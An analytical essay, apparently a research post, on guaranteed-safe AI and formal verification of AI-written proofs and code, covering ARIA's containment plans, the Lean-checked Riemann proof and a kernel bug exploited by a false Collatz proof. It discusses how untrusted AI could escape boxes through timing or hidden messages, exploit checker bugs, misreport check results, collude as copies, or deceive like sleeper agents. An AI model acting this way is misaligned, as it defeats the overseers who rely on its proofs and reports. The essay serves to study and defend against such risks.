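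The third example comes closest to the box that the thesis omits. Each AI agent would run in its own compartment and hold unforgeable digital tokens for the tools, files and network addresses it may use. It could pass powers to another agent, but never more than it had. ARIA assumed that an attacker might take control of the agent, and wrote that the goal "is not to make the agent benign". It wanted a proof that even then the agent could use only the powers it already held.

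In the water-tank example, the AI might hold one token for reading the gauge and another for proposing a schedule, but none for sending email. The original safety proof assumed that the AI had no outputs except the schedule. Verifying the compartment would prove that assumption, at least for the software channels the proof covers. The AI could still send signals through the timing of its replies or, if it can add comments, persuade whoever reads its schedules.

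By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, and its programme page gives the containment of AI agents as one of their aims. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a continuing theory project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

ARIA asked applicants how they would use AI, check their specifications and keep quality high as the work grew, but not how they would confine the AI that writes their own code and proofs. An independent red team can watch the builders throughout and gets one week in every eight to try to break each system. It could find a flaw that the builders' AI planted. But ARIA expected both teams to rely on AI, and if both use the same dishonest model, the red team's copy may not report what the builders' copy did.

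### Dalrymple's growing trust in AI

While the programme was changing, Dalrymple came to think current AI models were more trustworthy than he had expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

In the July interview, he gave two kinds of evidence. He had been asking each new language model probing questions for years, and several models since 2025 had struck him as increasingly wise, though he admitted that his impressions were stronger than the published evidence. He also relied on experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Hitler. He inferred that models represent good and evil as opposite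 ends of a single scale, and that training in one virtue should therefore improve a model's behaviour in general.

The experiments support the idea that one kind of bad behaviour can lead to other kinds. They are weaker evidence that a model that behaves well in conversation will also do so when the stakes are high, because a deceptive model would also try to seem wise. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, for example, behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

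Dalrymple still expected some rogue AIs, but he hoped that a coalition of good ones would contain them, using proofs to rely on one another's work. If 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority will never vote to defect. If their decisions are independent, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is less than one in 10²⁷. But if they are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they might all defect together, with a probability of up to one in 1,000 a day, or about 31 per cent over a year. Dalrymple thought that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using different underlying models would make them safer still.

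His views on training are hard to reconcile with his plan for the proof tools. He said that rewarding a model for passing tests, or for satisfying an unwise verification mechanism, pulls it towards deception. Yet in November he had hoped that AI companies would train models with a proof checker, which has no wisdom at all. He could reply that deception doesn't work on a sound checker, so training never rewards it. This is a good reply if the specification is complete, but if it has gaps, training rewards the AI for exploiting them, and people would be making the generator less trustworthy in order to get better proofs from it.

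Other researchers were less reassured about current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that AIs were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Asking another copy of the AI to review the work helped only up to a point. In the 2026 thesis, the hard-to-check tasks are drafting specifications and listing assumptions. Transformer also quoted Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman.

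### A retreat or a restatement

ARIA's May 2026 call is at least as confident about proofs from untrusted AI as the 2024 thesis, which suggests that ARIA had not retreated from the narrow claim. ARIA wrote that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". It also warned that a specification may be incomplete, that designers may overlook real attacks, and that assumptions may fail once people use the system. These warnings attach conditions to the claim, but the conditions were already part of the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024.

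ARIA's published reasons for the change did not include a failure of checking or containment. Dalrymple still thought in July that both were technically possible. He described the programme's approach as treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which engineers can use if they build a strong enough vessel around it. He called containment the easy part, and thought people could build containers that a superintelligence couldn't escape for another 20 or 30 years, after which it might exploit new physics. He thought it was harder to get useful work out of an AI that people cannot safely talk to.

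For that he still relied on unique answers. People would ask the boxed AI for the design of a protective mask, say, and add about 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified and the AI had no room to engrave a hidden message on the mask. Dalrymple estimated that tasks people could specify this way generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, which answers the commenter who had asked in early 2025 how much valuable work the approach would cover. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

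The programme no longer tries to show that people can safely use a superhuman AI whatever its motives. Ammann had called guaranteed safe AI a "high security containment solution" in early 2025, so she probably left containment out of the thesis because the programme's scope had changed, not because she had stopped believing in it. If frontier models stop being steerable before 2030, the proofs in ARIA's database will still be valid, but the thesis includes no plan for containing the agents that write them.

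## How the narrower claim has fared, 2025 and 2026

The narrow claim, that a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, had its most prominent test in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

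### Checking a proof without reading it

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which assigns a number to every complex number s except 1. It states that

if ζ(s) = 0, then s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the real part of s is ½.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain that the statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Because Claude couldn't choose the question, it couldn't use the trick described on Comparator's page, in which a solver fills a blank in the question with something trivial.

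A dishonest solver could still prove a different statement under the same name, for example by changing the definition of ζ. Volunteers therefore wrote a file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

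Another way to cheat is to add an axiom. If the Riemann hypothesis is itself an axiom, its proof takes one line. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, searched all 175,187 source files for hidden assumptions and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without comment.

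After that, only the steps of the proof remained to be checked. Lean's kernel accepted every file in Rubinstein's run. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. It took less than half an hour on Sutherland's machine. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

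They had to trust Mathlib's definitions, the three axioms, the checkers and their own computers, but they did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or understand why the proof works. Appel and colleagues would have recognised this as the narrow claim, with a small trusted base and an enormous proof outside it.

Claude also helped to test the proof it had found, though, because Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A dishonest assistant could report that a check had passed when it had failed. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log, and anyone can rerun the checkers by hand, so a false report would probably have been discovered soon. A private user with a single assistant and no volunteers would be at greater risk of being misled.

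The checks also called for some containment, because Lean files can run code during compilation. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in a sandbox first. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers worked on an export of the proof that contains no code to run. Such precautions are easy to skip. Rubinstein ran one later check without the sandbox that Comparator normally uses, because his computer cluster did not allow it, although Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation. Such a failure does not affect the narrow claim, because a proof can be valid even if the AI that wrote it has escaped, but it is a serious problem for the broad claim.

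On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six checkers accepted it. Two valid proofs of such different lengths illustrate how much freedom a generator has in what it writes. Under Ammann's limit of one bit per answer, people would have to delete both proofs after checking them, but mathematicians want to study them. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

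### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Four months earlier, a similar check had failed. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted Kumar's proof, but it was invalid.

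Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report. Until users installed the fix, a dishonest author who knew about the bug could have made Lean accept any theorem.

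Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one. Its developers had recently fixed it, but the false proof passed a version that was a week out of date. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

A second checker gives much less protection against a hostile prover than against a careless one. If the two checkers have unrelated bugs, an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past both, but a prover who knows a bug in each can write a proof that gets past both every time. The second checker still makes the attack harder, since the prover has to find two bugs.

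Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, went further in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and he compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught them all. Second checkers are useful, but people have to keep them up to date.

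Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) why this became urgent. People had found very few serious bugs in the kernel for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Some users began to wonder whether an AI asked for a hard proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any AI try this without being asked. That is reassuring about current models, but the narrower claim is supposed to hold even for an AI that would try.

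The lasting solution is a checker with a proof of its own soundness. Breitner first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each step in a simpler logic as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with one general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura states in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a contradiction. The checker also gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

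Claude wrote con-leche, the program that later checked Claude's most famous proof. The narrow claim covers this too, since the validity of the proof that con-leche is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it. But Lean's official kernel, which failed in July, checked that soundness proof, so some trust in the kernel is still needed. A person also has to read the soundness theorem and confirm that it states the right thing. Finally, the theorem is about con-leche's source code, and the compiler that turns the source into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same flaw.

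A small checker that experts had used for years contained mistakes that an AI could find, and Lean's developers needed AI to produce something stronger. These findings correct Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 view that a few hundred lines of readable code would be enough. Dalrymple's 2024 requirement that the checker be formally verified has held up better.

### What people learn from "checked in Lean"

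OpenAI had released mathematics with far less checking in October 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced results from an unreleased model, collected in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. The company warned that some of the others "could have issues", as Lance Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), his guide to the computer science papers.

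OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Buzzard, whose Xena Project teaches mathematicians to use Lean, confirms in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three had Lean code.

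This is what the narrow claim predicts, but it is weak evidence for the claim. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no code, so the error would probably have been in an unchecked manuscript even if checking made no difference. The better reason for confidence is that a wrong sign in a formal proof makes some later step fail to follow, and the checker rejects that step.

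A wrong sign in the *statement* is a different problem, and most of Buzzard's advice is about statements. He asks four questions of any AI-written proof: does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language, does the code compile, is the theorem it proves the one people believe it proves, and is the proof valid or does it exploit a bug in the checker? The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria for the Riemann hypothesis. By mid-November, nobody had answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers.

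Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who assumed from the Lean code that a computer had checked a paper's main result would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

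Buzzard also shows how easy it is to state a theorem incorrectly. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tries will find the mistake.

Mistakes that make the statement too weak are more dangerous. If somebody accidentally restricts Fermat's Last Theorem to values of n that are multiples of 4, the statement is still true, and Fermat could prove it in the seventeenth century. A correct proof would pass every check, and nothing would indicate that almost all of the theorem was missing.

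This matters for a case Buzzard discusses, the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom announced in October 2026. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement, and Buzzard had not met anybody who had carefully checked all the important ones. He wrote that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's AI managed to prove it.

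That is good evidence against accidental errors, most of which would make such a precise list false, but poor evidence against deliberate errors by a hostile AI that writes both the definitions and the proof. AI wrote both here. If the definition of one group on the list were loose enough to fit every finite simple group, the classification would be trivially true. There is no sign that this happened. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case by comparison, because Mathlib already had all the definitions needed to state it.

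People can also misjudge what has been checked when a formal proof accompanies a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof establishes that solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales lists the result, for a fluid driven by an outside force, among theorems that people have formalised. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen object that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument, so it gives no assurance about the text that mathematicians will read, even if the formal theorem is correct. An AI translator can fill a gap in a written proof or take another route, and Lean will accept the result with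 no sign that the original had a gap.

### Programs and their specifications

In software, the statement being proved is usually the weak point. Most programs have their own specification, which few people have read and nobody has used for anything else. By contrast, mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A programmer might specify that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes only a line or two. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, the same number of times. A web browser or a pump controller needs a much longer list of requirements, and nobody knows when that list is complete.

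*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, measured how well AI can write a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification, a task called vericoding. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures don't rank the languages exactly, and models have improved a great deal since then.

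Adding a plain-English description of the task made little difference to these rates. This is unsurprising, because the checker tests programs only against the formal specification. The success rates therefore measure only whether programs match the specification somebody wrote. Anthropic's later work on 123 open-source libraries has the same limit, since each proof covers only the security properties somebody chose to state.

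*Formalizing CPython* (2026), by David Andrews and Chao Zhang, describes a project that began without a specification. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a manual but no precise definition, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026 they had 613,318 lines of Lean and had accepted the copies of 4,071 functions.

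One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For whole numbers that start at *lo*, go up in positive steps of *step* and stay below *hi*, it calculates

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step,

rounded down. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3 this gives 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy has to imitate how the computer's arithmetic wraps round when a number passes 2⁶⁴, and every proof about it assumes that *step* is not zero. The proofs are no help if some other part of CPython calls the function with a step of zero.

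Andrews and Zhang have no proof that a copy matches the original C code, so they rely on tests. Before work on a function's proofs begins, its copy must match Python's own results on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second AI agent later reviews the work. The tests will probably catch most accidental copying errors, but a hostile AI could plant an error that affects only one input in a trillion, and the tests would almost certainly miss it. The copy is therefore a small world model, with the same weakness against an adversary as the larger ones.

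The project was still very useful, because writing the proofs led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of them describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the program or corrupt its memory. People can verify a bug by running the code that triggers it, so these findings don't depend on trusting the AI or on the Lean copy being perfect. The theorems are harder to rely on, since each one applies to real Python only to the extent that the copy matches it.

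### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers have proved limits on what any AI can do in this area. The practical importance of these limits depends on whether they apply to checking a single output or only to more ambitious goals.

Bastounis and his co-authors consider an AI that has to translate mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning, which includes working out what ambiguous passages mean. They prove that no algorithm can do this in general, and they measure the difficulty by how many limits a solution would need. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, needs one. No algorithm solves it, but a simple procedure gets it right in the limit. The procedure runs the program for n steps, answers "yes" if it has stopped and "no" if it hasn't, and then repeats with a larger n. The answer is eventually correct and stays correct, although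 nobody can tell when that point has come. Other problems need a limit of limits, and so on. The paper proves that no finite number of limits is enough to resolve ambiguities in mathematical text.

For example, readers often settle an ambiguity by assuming that the writer meant whichever reading is true. A translator that followed this rule would have to know which of two mathematical statements is true, and that can be arbitrarily hard.

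The theorem assumes that the translator must handle every possible text. It doesn't prevent a person or an AI from translating a particular statement correctly. Nor does it affect the checking of a formal proof once the statement is fixed, so the Riemann hypothesis example still stands. But it counts against any plan to have an AI turn whatever people write into a faithful specification without anyone reading the result. Even a method that only had to become correct in the limit, the weakest kind of guarantee ARIA accepted for estimates of risk, could not do this for every text.

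In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved a different limit, that no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call an AI safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always does at least as well as a human.

A simplified version of the argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose an AI can answer "it stops", "it never stops" or nothing when asked whether a program stops. A program G asks the AI about G itself. G stops if the AI answers "it never stops" and runs forever otherwise. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI has to stay silent, and G runs forever. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can follow this reasoning and answer that G never stops, but the AI can't give that answer, because doing so would make G stop.

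Under the theorem's strict definitions, an AI that falls short of a human on even one contrived question is not an AGI, so the theorem does not rule out a safe and trusted AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything else. The theorem also concerns an AI whose claims people accept because they assume it is safe. Under the narrow claim, people do not assume the generator is safe, and a checker examines each proof instead.

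The theorem does apply if the generator and the checker together count as one system that people trust. Because of G, that system must sometimes give no answer. But a sound checker was never guaranteed to receive a proof of every true statement. A missing answer makes the system incomplete without making the answers that passed any less reliable.
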